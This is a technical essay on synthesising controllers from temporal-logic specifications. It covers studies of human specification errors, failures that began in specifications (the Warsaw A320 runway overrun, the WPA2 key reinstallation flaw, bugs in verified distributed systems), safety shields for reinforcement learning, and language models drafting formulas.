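To validate a specification for synthesis, an engineer has to understand each formula and also judge whether every behaviour that satisfies the specification is acceptable, since the tool may return any of them. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested something close to this with signal temporal logic, which adds numerical signals and time limits to the operators of LTL. For example, G[0,10](x < 5) means that x stays below 5 from time 0 to time 10.

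Their 62 participants judged specifications for the blue team in a game of capture the flag on a grid. To win, a blue agent had to avoid the red agents, reach a flag and bring it home. Each participant saw 30 of 60 cases and chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins the game.
- It is invalid, because no plan satisfies it.
- It is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it lets blue lose.

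The second answer resembles over-specification and the third under-specification. On average, participants answered 45 per cent of the cases correctly (standard deviation 20 percentage points). Random guessing among the three answers would have scored about 33 per cent, but always answering "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent, because half of the specifications were valid.

Participants were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose, so most of their mistakes were the more dangerous kind, approving a faulty specification. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. An engineer who checks specifications this way would approve the arbiter specification without its rule against unrequested grants, because she can easily imagine a good arbiter that satisfies the remaining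 rules.

This experiment also doesn't give an error rate for engineers. Only 13 of the 62 participants rated themselves as familiar with formal methods, and all of them were new to the game. Familiarity correlated only weakly with a higher score (0.28). The familiar group was very confident, and just as confident when its answers were wrong, so an engineer's confidence that a specification is right is poor evidence that it is.

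Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed people could interpret temporal logic specifications. None had tested this on anyone but its own authors.

### Whether patterns and plain words help

Named patterns like the one in the forklift specification are meant to spare engineers the details of temporal logic. Dwyer and colleagues collected the best-known set from industrial and academic specifications, and Spectra supports most of them. Patterns should at least prevent some of the most common mistakes, because a template for "every request eventually gets a grant" already includes the G operator.

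The Tel Aviv students used Spectra's additions to plain temporal logic extensively, and one team praised the language as simple, but they often found the patterns unclear. One team could not tell whether "P becomes true after Q" meant that P held for one step or forever, or whether P could become true in the current step. Two teams tried patterns and gave them up. One did so because the patterns always made its specification unrealizable. The other replaced its pattern with ONCE, an operator for "this has happened at some point", which the team understood immediately.

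Ma’ayan and Maoz conclude that a construct can hide too much. An engineer who uses a pattern still has to know exactly what it means. Their study did not compare students who used patterns with students who wrote the same requirements without them, so it shows what can go wrong with patterns but not whether they reduce errors overall.

In the capture-the-flag experiment, Siu and colleagues presented each specification as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The difficulty was therefore not just in remembering what the symbols meant.

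English words for operators can even mislead. The 2021 logic class used Electrum, where X is written "after", so "after red" meant that red is on at the next step. Some students used the word as in ordinary English and wrote "red after (not red)". Electrum parsed this as "red" and "after (not red)" with an implicit "and" between them, so it accepted the formula with a meaning the students had not intended.

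The course later renamed the operator "next_state", and the researchers' data suggest that this helped. The board responsible for Alloy, a related modelling language, also agreed that the language should stop inserting "and" between terms on the same line. The students' formula would then produce an error message, which is a modest but reliable improvement over letting the mistake go unnoticed.

### Whether training helps

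Experience seems to help, since the researchers who had used LTL made fewer mistakes than the logic students. But more than a quarter of the formulas the researchers wrote were still wrong. The 2021 class had already had four lectures, a lab session and two assignments on LTL.

The embedded systems students took one test after only reading a textbook and another after a lecture. Their error rate in writing formulas fell from 66 to 63 per cent. The second test was harder, so this probably understates the improvement. The students on the synthesis course did much better, getting 92 per cent of the questions in an LTL test right after one lecture in 2023. But they were final-year or master's students who had chosen the course, so the teaching may not explain the difference.

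*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes the LTL Tutor, which offers more systematic practice. The tutor creates wrong answers for multiple-choice questions by changing a correct formula in ways that match known misconceptions, such as removing a G. A learner's wrong choice therefore suggests what she has misunderstood. The tutor then gives her more questions that test the same misconception, and after five wrong answers it explains her most likely one.

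By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, getting 23 per cent wrong. A missing G was again the most common problem, found in 29 per cent of the wrong answers. The misconceptions therefore also occur outside the original classes. Prasad and colleagues do not report whether people who use the tutor go on to write better specifications.

When a learner chooses a wrong formula, the tutor can show her a run on which it differs from the right one. A synthesis tool can't do this for an engineer because it has only her formula, not the one she should have written. But it could check her formula against the same catalogue of misconceptions. Greenman and colleagues propose that tools check whether users meant what they wrote, especially when a formula matches a known mistake. For the infusion pump, the tool could show the engineer a run with two doses and prompt her to accept or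 reject it, which she could do without understanding the formula.

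## Failures that began in the specification

Tests show that people often make mistakes when writing short formulas, but the tests don't measure how often these mistakes make real systems fail. Few synthesised controllers are used outside the laboratory, so the evidence has to come from systems that people wrote by hand, sometimes with a proof. For each failure, one can ask whether a synthesis tool given the same specification would have reproduced the fault, reported that the specification was unrealizable, or made no difference.

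### How a system can meet its specification and still fail

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who study how engineers work out what a system should do, analysed such failures in the 1990s. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) defines a requirement as a condition on the environment, such as "the aircraft stops on the runway". A specification describes what the machine must do in enough detail that an engineer can build it without knowing anything more about the environment. Zave sums up their joint paper, *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, by saying that the environment is the only thing that matters to requirements.

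Facts about the environment connect the two. Zave and Jackson call these facts domain knowledge, and their test of a specification is

D, S ⊢ R

which means that the domain knowledge D and the specification S together must entail the requirement R. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach this as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

In synthesis, S corresponds to the guarantees, and the assumptions are the part of D that the engineer gives the tool. The tool never receives R, so it can't check the entailment. A system can therefore satisfy S and still fail in four ways:

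- The requirement is wrong, because people wanted something other than R.
- The domain knowledge is false, because the world doesn't behave as D states.
- The specification is incomplete, because D is true but D and S don't entail R.
- The fault is outside what anyone specified, for instance in the code that connects a verified program to a network.

### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. Two people died. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) sets out the conditions under which two of the braking devices could work:

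- The ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that reduce lift, extended only if the shock absorbers of both main landing gears were compressed or the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots.
- The thrust reversers deployed only if both shock absorbers were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each.

Other pilots had reported wind shear, so the crew approached about 20 knots faster than normal, and a tailwind added to their speed over the ground. They also banked to the right to counter a crosswind. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres past the start of the runway, but the left one touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres, with 1,275 metres of wet runway left. The spoilers and reversers unlocked only then. The wheel brakes, which had a separate condition, took effect about four seconds later. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at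 72 knots. The commission calculated that it would have needed roughly another 310 metres to stop.

The devices were presumably required to work whenever the aircraft is on the runway and never in flight. The logic satisfies this requirement only if the aircraft is on the runway exactly when the sensors meet the conditions, which was not the case for nine seconds.

A synthesis tool would have reproduced the fault. For the reversers, the specification is a single line:

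G(deploy ↔ (selected ∧ left ∧ right))

Here "selected" means that the pilots have asked for reverse thrust, and "left" and "right" mean that the landing gear's shock absorber on that side is compressed. The formula is realizable, and every controller that satisfies it waits for the left shock absorber to compress.

Suppose the engineer had instead written about the runway itself, using a signal "ground" that the controller can't read:

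- G((selected ∧ ground) → deploy)
- G(¬ground → ¬deploy)

A tool that accounts for what the controller can read would report that this specification is unrealizable. The environment can send the same sensor readings whether or not the aircraft is on the ground, so the controller must respond the same way in both cases and is wrong in one of them. The engineer could repair the specification by adding the assumption G(ground ↔ (left ∧ right)). This is the assumption that failed at Warsaw, but once it is written down, a colleague or a test pilot could question it.

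The tool couldn't have checked it for her. It would also accept G(ground ↔ (left ∨ right)), which unlocks the reversers as soon as one side touches down. That would have helped at Warsaw, but it could be dangerous if one wheel brushes the runway while the pilots are still deciding whether to climb away. Under a plain implication, a synthesised controller could have ignored the pilots for the rest of the landing once the first assumption had failed, whereas the real logic at least released the reversers when the left side came down.

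The commission named the crew's decisions, not the braking logic, as the cause. The crew had landed with a tailwind well above the permitted 10 knots when they could still have abandoned the landing. The commission also found that the aircraft's design and gaps in the operations manual had influenced them, and it recommended that Airbus consider an emergency override. The false assumption was therefore one of several contributing factors.

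### A proof that did not cover installing the key

*Key Reinstallation Attacks*, by Vanhoef and Piessens, describes a different kind of fault in WPA2, the protocol that protects most Wi-Fi networks. A device and an access point use a four-message handshake to agree on a fresh encryption key. The handshake had resisted attack for 14 years, and researchers had proved it secure.

The device installs the key when it receives the third message. If the access point doesn't receive the device's reply, it sends the third message again, and the device reinstalls the key. This resets the counter that supplies nonces, which are numbers that must never repeat under the same key. An attacker can cause this by blocking the reply.

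The key and the nonce determine a keystream k, which the device combines with a message m by exclusive or, written ⊕. If the device uses the same keystream for two messages, the attacker receives m₁ ⊕ k and m₂ ⊕ k. Combining them cancels k and leaves m₁ ⊕ m₂, so an attacker who can guess one message can read the other without learning the key.

The earlier proof covered the secrecy of the key and the agreement between the two sides, and both still hold during the attack. But users require that nobody else can read their traffic, and the secrecy of the key doesn't ensure this unless each device also installs the key only once, so the specification was incomplete.

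What synthesis would have done depends on how much of this the engineer wrote down. Consider two guarantees for a single key, where m3 means that the third message has arrived:

- G(m3 → install)
- G(install → X G ¬install)

Given only the first rule, the tool produces the vulnerable device. Given both, it reports that the specification is unrealizable, because the environment can send the third message twice. She would then see that the device should install the key only the first time. But she gets this help only if she already suspects that a second installation is harmful, and the people who proved the handshake secure had not included a rule against it.

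Researchers later built a model in which an attacker can exploit repeated nonces. The model exhibits the attack without countermeasures, and the researchers proved that the keys stay secret once countermeasures are added. The analysis took about 12 person-months, and they spent much of that time understanding the WPA2 standard, which synthesis would also have required.

### Bugs in three verified distributed systems

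Individual failures show what can go wrong, but a search of whole systems gives a better idea of where faults remain after a proof. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes in which several servers keep copies of the same data. Each has a machine-checked proof that the servers follow their protocol correctly. Each also has a shim layer, the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

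| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 0 | |
| Specification | 2 | no rule against carrying out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | a build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Shim layer: communication | 5 | the server expected a whole request from a single read |
| Shim layer: disk | 3 | the server discarded the old snapshot before it had saved the new one |
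| Shim layer: resource limits | 3 | the server ran out of stack memory |

They searched specifically for protocol bugs for more than eight months and found none. This is good evidence that the proofs worked, because such protocols are notoriously hard to program.

#### The missing rule in IronFleet

A network can deliver the same request twice, and clients repeat requests when they receive no answer. If a request adds 1 to a counter, the servers should recognise duplicates and add 1 only once. IronFleet's servers did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable duplicate detection, and the altered program still passed verification. They also proved that the specification allowed a single operation to leave the counter at any value.

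IronFleet's developers knew about the gap and did not consider it a bug. In their view, the property they set out to prove does not include protection against duplicates, and the application running on the servers could provide that protection. Fonseca and colleagues reply that most applications expect the servers to provide it.

Synthesis from this specification could have turned the gap into a real fault. The programmers included the protection even though the specification didn't require it, but a tool given only the specification could have left it out. Ehlers and Raman describe this risk in their argument about the lost cross-check, and here it arose in a real system with an expert team.

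Fonseca and colleagues explain the benefit of verification in similar terms. A verified component can violate a property only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the verifier has a matching flaw that hides it. With synthesis, a flaw in the specification can be enough. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the specification omits some property, a 10 per cent chance that a programmer gets it wrong, and a 50 per cent chance that a synthesis tool violates it when nothing requires it:

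| Method | Chance that the system violates the property |
|---|---|
| Program by hand, without verification | 10% |
| Synthesis | 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% |
| Program by hand, with verification | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% |

The percentages are invented, and the last row assumes that the two mistakes are independent. If the same misunderstanding causes both, verification loses much of its advantage. But the order of the rows is plausible for properties that a competent programmer would routinely include. The order would change for properties that programmers usually get wrong, because synthesis guarantees those whenever the specification contains them.

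Fonseca and colleagues also built a tool that looks for such omissions by disabling random parts of the program and verifying it again. If the program still passes, the specification may not require the disabled part. For three functions in IronFleet, the tool needed on average 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to find changes that disabled the protection against duplicates. The method works only if programmers wrote more than the specification required. In a synthesised program, it couldn't reveal the need for a feature that nobody had thought of and the synthesiser had not happened to include.

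The second specification bug was a mistake in a test program for Chapar. In the program, one client uploads a photo and then announces it in a post. A second client that reads the post should also find the photo. The check was supposed to fail if the photo was missing, but it tested the post instead, right after the program had established that the post existed, so it could never fail. If the same check had been used as a guarantee for synthesis, it would have been realizable and would have required nothing of the system.

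#### False assumptions about the network and the disk

All eleven bugs in the shim layer came from mismatches between the layer's actual behavior and the verified program's assumptions about it. The layer is part of the program's environment, so these were false assumptions about the environment.

Chapar's protocol, for example, assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates through UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. In one test, client A stored "NA" under a key and then replaced it with "Request". Client B read "Request" and stored a reply. The network then delivered the packet containing "NA" a second time, and a server applied the old update again. Client C could now read the reply but found "NA" instead of the request that had prompted it, which the proof was supposed to rule out.

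A synthesis tool told to assume a reliable network would have produced a server with the same weakness. Without that assumption, the tool would have had to produce a server that handled duplicates or report that the specification was unrealizable. Synthesis would therefore have helped an engineer who left the assumption out, but only if she didn't add it after such a report.

Some of the other bugs were ordinary programming mistakes in unverified code. Verdi deleted its old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash at the wrong moment lost data. Synthesis could prevent this if it also produced the recovery code, but the engineer would then have to describe how a disk behaves during a crash, and developers' mistakes about this caused all three disk bugs. The stack overflow is harder to classify because it occurred in code generated from a verified function, when one server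 had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover the function's memory use, and the specifications used for synthesis usually leave this out as well.

Synthesis tools can have much the same bugs as verification tools. IronFleet's build tool read the verifier's message that it had found no errors and stopped before the next message, which reported that the prover had crashed. As a result, it accepted any program, even one containing a plainly false claim. "Correct by construction" assumes that the synthesis tool has no such bug. An engineer can reduce this risk by checking the finished controller with a separate model checker, but this brings back the verification step that synthesis was meant to make unnecessary.

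### Faults around CompCert's verified core

CompCert is a compiler for the C programming language with a proof that compiled programs behave like their source code. According to Fonseca and colleagues, a study of 11 compilers found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. The testers generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results.

Six of the CompCert bugs produced wrong code without a warning. In one, a function that should have returned 1 returned 0, because the compiler mishandled a comparison between a negative number and a logical value. All six were in the unverified front end, which translates the C text for the verified part. In response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to some of this code. Synthesising only the verified part would not have removed these faults.

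Two other failures came from the description of the target processor. CompCert put the number −44,432 in an instruction that has room only for a 16-bit number, from −32,768 to 32,767. The formal description of the processor omitted this limit because the developers expected the assembler, the next program in the chain, to reject numbers that were too large. The assembler did reject them, so no faulty program resulted. Synthesis from that description could have produced the same instruction.

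In a third group of failures, the specification was incomplete. In a reply to Regehr, in *Trust, But Verify*, someone who worked on CompCert explains that random tests of versions 2.0 and 2.1 found several missing cases in which the compiler stopped with an internal error. These don't contradict the proof, which guarantees correct code only if compilation succeeds. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the same guarantee, just as an arbiter that never issues a grant satisfies mutual exclusion. Nobody would write such a compiler by hand, so the gap matters less in verification than it would in synthesis.

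The tests also support formal methods. The testers found bugs in the middle part of every other compiler they tried, which rearranges programs to make them faster, but found none in that part of CompCert. By early 2011 they had spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert's development version without finding a program that it compiled into wrong code. Synthesis offers the same protection against mistakes in the part it produces.

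### When engineers verify the design but not the code

In some projects, engineers prove properties of a design and then write the program separately. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) describes a gap between the design and the program in ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates other distributed programs. The protocol treats an action as one indivisible step, but the program carries it out as several concurrent operations to save time. A model of the protocol can't reveal a bug that depends on what happens between those operations. Such gaps were also common in the specifications of other systems, including MongoDB and etcd.

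Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* similarly argues that programmers still rely on their own assumptions when they write code from the formal specification of Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements. Antithesis sells software testing, so it benefits from this conclusion, but it also grants that Raft implementations would contain far more bugs without a formal specification.

Synthesis would remove a source of faults here, because nobody would have to translate the specification into code by hand. The benefit depends on how detailed the specification is. If it contains only the indivisible step, the engineer is assuming that the computer can carry out that step indivisibly. If she specifies the smaller operations instead, the tool has to find a controller that works for every order in which they can finish. That would catch the kind of bug that the ZooKeeper model missed,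 but she has to describe the operations first. If programmers later rewrite the synthesised code to make it faster, it is no longer guaranteed to match the specification.

### What counts of faults can show

Many faults counted in industry also began in the specification. Robyn Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems*, examined 387 software errors from the spacecraft Voyager and Galileo. Most of the errors that threatened safety arose because the documented requirements differed from what the system needed, or because developers had misunderstood how the software interacted with the rest of the spacecraft. Both causes fit Zave and Jackson's scheme. But testers found these errors during integration and system testing, after programmers had removed many coding errors from the separate modules.

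*Out of Control*, a guide that the UK Health and Safety Executive first published in 1995, covers 34 incidents involving industrial control systems. It assigns each a primary cause:

| Primary cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 21% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 6% |

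The Executive warns that the sample is too small to support general conclusions. The categories also don't separate contradictory specifications, which a realizability check could have exposed, from incomplete ones, which it would probably have accepted.

The share of failures that began in the specification can rise even if no specification gets worse. If synthesis had prevented all five incidents in the table's design and implementation row, 29 would remain, and that share would rise from 44 to 52 per cent. In a system where a proof has removed every implementation fault, the share of faults in the specification or outside the proof is 100 per cent by definition. The 16 bugs in the verified distributed systems therefore don't show that verification moved difficulty into the specification. Showing that would require the number of specification faults with and without verification.

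For a partial comparison, Fonseca and colleagues also sampled 555 bug reports from March 2015 to March 2016 for four widely used distributed systems without such proofs. Only 12, about 2 per cent, concerned the protocol, while 230 concerned storage on a single machine and 160 management tools. About 70 per cent of the sample came from one system, Cassandra, and they caution against comparing these totals with those for the prototypes, which are much smaller and have few users. But if the sample is at all typical, a perfect method for producing the protocol would prevent only a small share of reported bugs, though protocol bugs may be unusually serious, which a count doesn't reflect. Many of the remaining 98 per cent may be implementation mistakes in parts that nobody has yet tried to specify, so they are not evidence against synthesis.

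The most relevant figure for specifications that people wrote for formal tools comes from hardware. Beer and colleagues at IBM reported in 1997 that in the first verification runs on a new design, typically 20 per cent of the formulas passed vacuously, like the check on the photo in Chapar. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the description of the environment. They based the figure on their experience and gave no count of formulas, and it describes first attempts that engineers later corrected.

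The figure is still a warning for synthesis. A vacuous pass can come from an assumption that rules out the situation a guarantee was meant to cover, and synthesis is just as exposed to that mistake. Some vacuous passes come instead from the design, such as a circuit that can never reach the state a formula describes, and these cannot arise before a design exists.

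## Whether specifying only safety lightens the burden

An engineer who synthesises a complete controller must specify all of its requirements at once, but she can specify less by synthesising a shield. A shield monitors another controller and overrides actions that would break a safety specification. The engineer states only what must never happen and leaves performance to the other controller, which may be handwritten or learned by trial and error.

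Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, proposed this for hardware. They argue that a complete specification can be as hard to write as the design itself, while the critical properties are usually few and fairly easy to state. One of their examples is a controller for traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may have to respond to car sensors, pedestrian buttons and even the weather, but the shield's specification has only three rules:

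- The two roads never have green lights at the same time.
- Both lights are red while an emergency vehicle approaches.
- Green never passes from one road to the other without a step in which both lights are red.

A circuit that kept both lights red forever would satisfy all three. Bloem and colleagues therefore also require the shield to change the controller's output only when necessary, and as little as possible. The shield can then preserve behaviour that the engineer never specified, because the controller already supplies it.

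The shield was tested on a controller with two deliberate bugs. One bug occasionally switched green straight from the farm road to the highway, and the other left the farm road's light green when an emergency vehicle came. The shield corrected both errors as they occurred and otherwise copied the controller's output.

A correction can still disrupt the controller. In another test, a faulty AMBA arbiter started a burst of transfers too early, and the shield blocked it. The arbiter carried on as if the burst had started, so the next burst had to wait until the blocked one would have ended.

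### A shield for a water tank

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted shields to reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries out actions and learns from numerical rewards. In one example, the agent controls the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot water tank. It has to learn to save energy, although nobody knows exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The engineer supplies two things:

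- **Safety specification:** the level stays above 0 and below 100 litres, and the valve keeps each new setting for at least three seconds.
- **Environment model:** between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, none flow in while it is closed, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out.

The tool constructs the shield in four steps:

1. It translates the specification into a safety automaton, which enters an error state as soon as a run breaks a rule. This automaton keeps track of how recently the valve changed.
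2. It combines the automaton with the model to form a game with 602 positions. The environment determines how the water level changes, and the controller sets the valve.
3. It removes the positions from which the environment can force an error, working backwards until nothing changes. The remaining positions are the winning ones.
4. It builds a shield that permits an action only if the action keeps the game in a winning position.

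The third step can be followed in whole litres. If the valve has to stay open for one more second and the tank holds 98 litres, the level could reach 100, so the tool removes that position. Working backwards gives:

| Seconds the valve must still stay open | Levels that the tool removes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98 litres or more |
| 2 | 96 litres or more |
| 3 | 94 litres or more |

The shield therefore prevents the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres. It also prevents the agent from closing the valve below 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could then empty the tank. The tool derived both limits from the specification and the model, which spares the engineer some error-prone arithmetic.

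A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. Either way, the agent is free to look for the valve settings that use the least energy.

### Violations, reward and scale

In the early experiments, Alshiekh and colleagues synthesised shields for two grid worlds, a simulated car and the tank, each in about two seconds or less. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Agents for the tank found an optimal policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. The grid-world shields relied on exact models of their environments, which engineers seldom have.

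Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested probabilistic shields. The user sets a threshold, and the shield blocks any action whose risk of eventually leading to an unsafe state exceeds that threshold, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. On a grid with slippery tiles beside lava, shielded agents earned high rewards early and had few accidents. The unshielded agent also learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. On a second grid, where an adversary tries to catch the agent, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the adversary effectively.

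*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) tests shields in the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. Without a shield, the agent met this requirement in 19 per cent of training episodes, while agents with shields always met it. Two learning methods that discourage violations without blocking actions were also safe, but earned only about 20 points in training, compared with more than 220 for every shielded agent.

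These are small problems. Pranger and Könighofer's tool stores every state separately, which limits it to small state spaces. The tank has about 600 positions, so two tanks that share a pump would have roughly 360,000, and three would have 216 million. In the 2015 experiments on the AMBA arbiter, one property took a tenth of a second, a combination of four took 242 seconds, and some combinations ran for more than an hour without a result. Bloem and colleagues did not expect these running times to matter in practice, because systems usually have few critical properties.

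Better algorithms help to some extent. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) studies shields that also limit how quickly quantities change. Two optimised procedures were much faster than the basic one in tests with a 60-second limit. In simulations, the stricter shields tended to keep the agent away from high speeds and sharp turns.

### A rule that forbids every move

The safety property is short, but it can still be wrong. Suppose a robot has to cross a slippery floor beside a pool of lava, and each step carries a one-in-a-million risk of sliding in, while standing still carries none. If the engineer writes "never touch the lava", the shield blocks every step, and the robot never moves. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that classical shields can block most actions because they reject any action that could lead to a bad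 state, however small the probability.

The engineer can permit some risk instead, but she then has to decide what the limit applies to. Pranger and Könighofer say that their shields provably enforce a risk threshold, but they define it as a limit on the risk of a single action followed by the safest possible behaviour. With a threshold of 5 per cent, an agent could take a 4 per cent risk twenty times, and its chance of an accident would be 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56 per cent. Heck and colleagues also note that the usual probabilistic shields do not guarantee a limit on the total risk.

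They also prove that no shield can guarantee such a limit without interfering with some safe agents. Suppose a robot enters the left or right corridor with equal probability, and each corridor has a shortcut that always ends in a crash. The engineer permits a total crash risk of 50 per cent. An agent that takes only one of the shortcuts stays within this limit, but an agent that takes both always crashes. The shield observes only the corridor the robot has entered, so it can't determine what the agent would have done in the other. To guarantee the limit, it must block one of the shortcuts, which interferes with an agent that takes only that shortcut and was already within the limit.

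Heck and colleagues offer several compromises between safety and permissiveness. Their optimistic shields block few actions but give a weaker safety guarantee. Their pessimistic shields permitted the same actions as classical ones in the experiments. A third kind guarantees the limit and allows more actions as it processes records of the agent's behaviour, but it can need many records. The engineer doesn't have to choose among these compromises when the safety rules are absolute.

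### Translating sensor readings into symbols

A shield works with symbols such as "level 93", so somebody has to write the function that produces them from sensor readings. Suppose the tank's level sensor sits above the bottom, with two litres of water below it, and the engineer forgets to add them to the reading. The shield lets the agent open the valve at a reading of 93, when the tank holds 95 litres. Three seconds later, the water may reach 101 litres and overflow the tank. The readings rise and fall as the model predicts, so the engineer can't detect the mistake from them.

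Some experiments avoid this task. In Alshiekh and colleagues' version of Seaquest, the agent received only images of the screen, but the shield received its inputs, including the oxygen level, from the simulator's internal state. Pranger and Könighofer generate the model automatically from the definition of their grid worlds, so they don't need a separate translation function. A real robot doesn't come with such a definition. Georgescu and colleagues warn that continuous physical systems may be hard to divide into the discrete states that their specifications require.

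### A model that omits a hazard

The shield's guarantee also depends on the environment model. If high water pressure can push 3 litres per second into the tank, opening the valve at 93 litres can raise the level to 102. The safety specification is still right, and the shield enforces it correctly within the model, but the model has the wrong flow rate. With the correct rate, the tool would have set the limit at 90 litres.

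In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the controller wins the game as soon as the environment departs from the model. From that point on, the shield may permit every action, much as a synthesised controller may stop meeting its guarantees after an assumption fails.

Georgescu and colleagues measured the effect of such a mistake on a mine pump. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which could explode. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. After training, the researchers broke this assumption:

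| Controller | Success in training | Success after the change | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesised from the original specification | 100% | 0% | −821 |
| Synthesised from the repaired specification | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |
| Learning agent with a fixed shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Learning agent with a shield that repairs its specification | 100% | 100% | −765 |

The fixed shield failed as completely as the controller synthesised from the original specification. The repaired specification gives methane priority, so the pump no longer has to run when both dangers are present. With this specification, the learning agent earned more reward than the synthesised controller and was just as safe. This supports leaving performance to a learner, provided the hazards are in the model. The fixed shield also failed in Seaquest, where its success rate fell from 100 per cent to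 zero when oxygen started to run out twice as fast below a certain level.

Several researchers try to learn the model from data instead. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues write in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the usual requirement of knowing the dynamics relevant to safety is "seldom met in practice". A single estimate of each probability is not enough. If a robot crosses a tile 50 times without slipping, the estimated risk is zero, but a tile with a 5 per cent risk of slipping would produce the same record about 8 per cent of the time.

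Their method computes a range for each probability that contains the true value with high confidence, then protects against the worst value in the range. In their experiments, these shields kept agents safe, and rewards recovered as the number of samples grew, while shields based on single estimates could violate the safety specification. The engineer still has to write the safety formula, define the states and obtain samples from earlier runs or a simulator. The guarantee no longer applies if the environment changes afterwards.

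*RECREG* (2026) includes a mode that learns directly how dangerous actions are, without an explicit model. Learning in this mode is guaranteed to converge, but that is a weaker guarantee than one that covers the agent's first action.

### Compared with complete synthesis

How much work a shield saves depends on the system. The traffic-light shield needs three rules and no model of the traffic, because the rules concern only the controller's inputs and outputs. The tank shield needs a model, but a small one that leaves out energy. For larger systems, Pranger and Könighofer write that building the model can take a lot of work, and that simplifying it without losing the safety guarantee takes considerable expertise. Much of the burden then moves from the list of requirements to the environment model. Complete synthesis also needs assumptions about the environment, so the shield still requires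 less writing overall.

Omitting an objective from the specification also does less harm with a shield than with full synthesis. A synthesis tool given only mutual exclusion could return a bus arbiter that never grants anything. If a shield enforces that rule on an arbiter that a programmer wrote to serve both clients, it lets the arbiter's grants through.

But the shield would also accept an arbiter that never grants anything. Georgescu and colleagues' shields also block actions that would make a recurring goal impossible to reach. The goal then stays achievable as long as the assumptions hold, but the agent need not pursue it. If the other controller is a learner, somebody also has to express the objective as a reward. An agent rewarded only for saving energy might keep the tank at 5 litres, which satisfies the safety specification but leaves too little hot water for a bath.

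Omitting a hazard from the specification is as dangerous when shielding a learning agent as when synthesizing the complete system. For example, a shield built from the early forklift specification would have permitted overlifting. A learning agent explores by trying actions, so it could destroy the lifting mechanism before learning to avoid overlifting.

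## Whether language models can write the specification

If most of the remaining work is in the specification, language models could reduce it, because they can translate an English description into a formula. How much work they save depends on how often the formula is right and how an engineer can check it.

### From a description to a controller

Building a controller this way takes four steps:

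1. A person describes the system in English.
2. A language model translates the description into a temporal formula. If a parser rejects the formula's syntax, the model tries again.
3. A synthesis tool produces a controller or reports that the formula is unrealizable.
4. The person runs the controller in a simulation.

She can confirm the meaning after the second step, by reading the formula or looking at examples of what it allows, or after the fourth step, by watching the controller.

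*Natural Synthesis* (2026) tests the translation and the construction of the controller. One of its examples is a circuit that signals when all its clients have finished. With two clients, whose signals are f1 and f2, and an output "done", the specification is:

- (¬done W f1) ∧ (¬done W f2)
- G(done → X((¬done W f1) ∧ (¬done W f2)))
- G((F f1 ∧ F f2) → F done)

The first two lines have the same form as the arbiter's rule against unrequested grants. If a language model left out the first line, the specification would still be realizable, but the circuit could signal "done" before either client had finished.

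### Three standards for a generated formula

A generated specification can meet three increasingly demanding standards:

| Standard | What it compares | What can decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic validity | the text and the rules of the language | a parser |
| Agreement with a reference | two formulas | an equivalence checker, if it finishes in time |
| Agreement with intent | a formula and what the user wants | the user |

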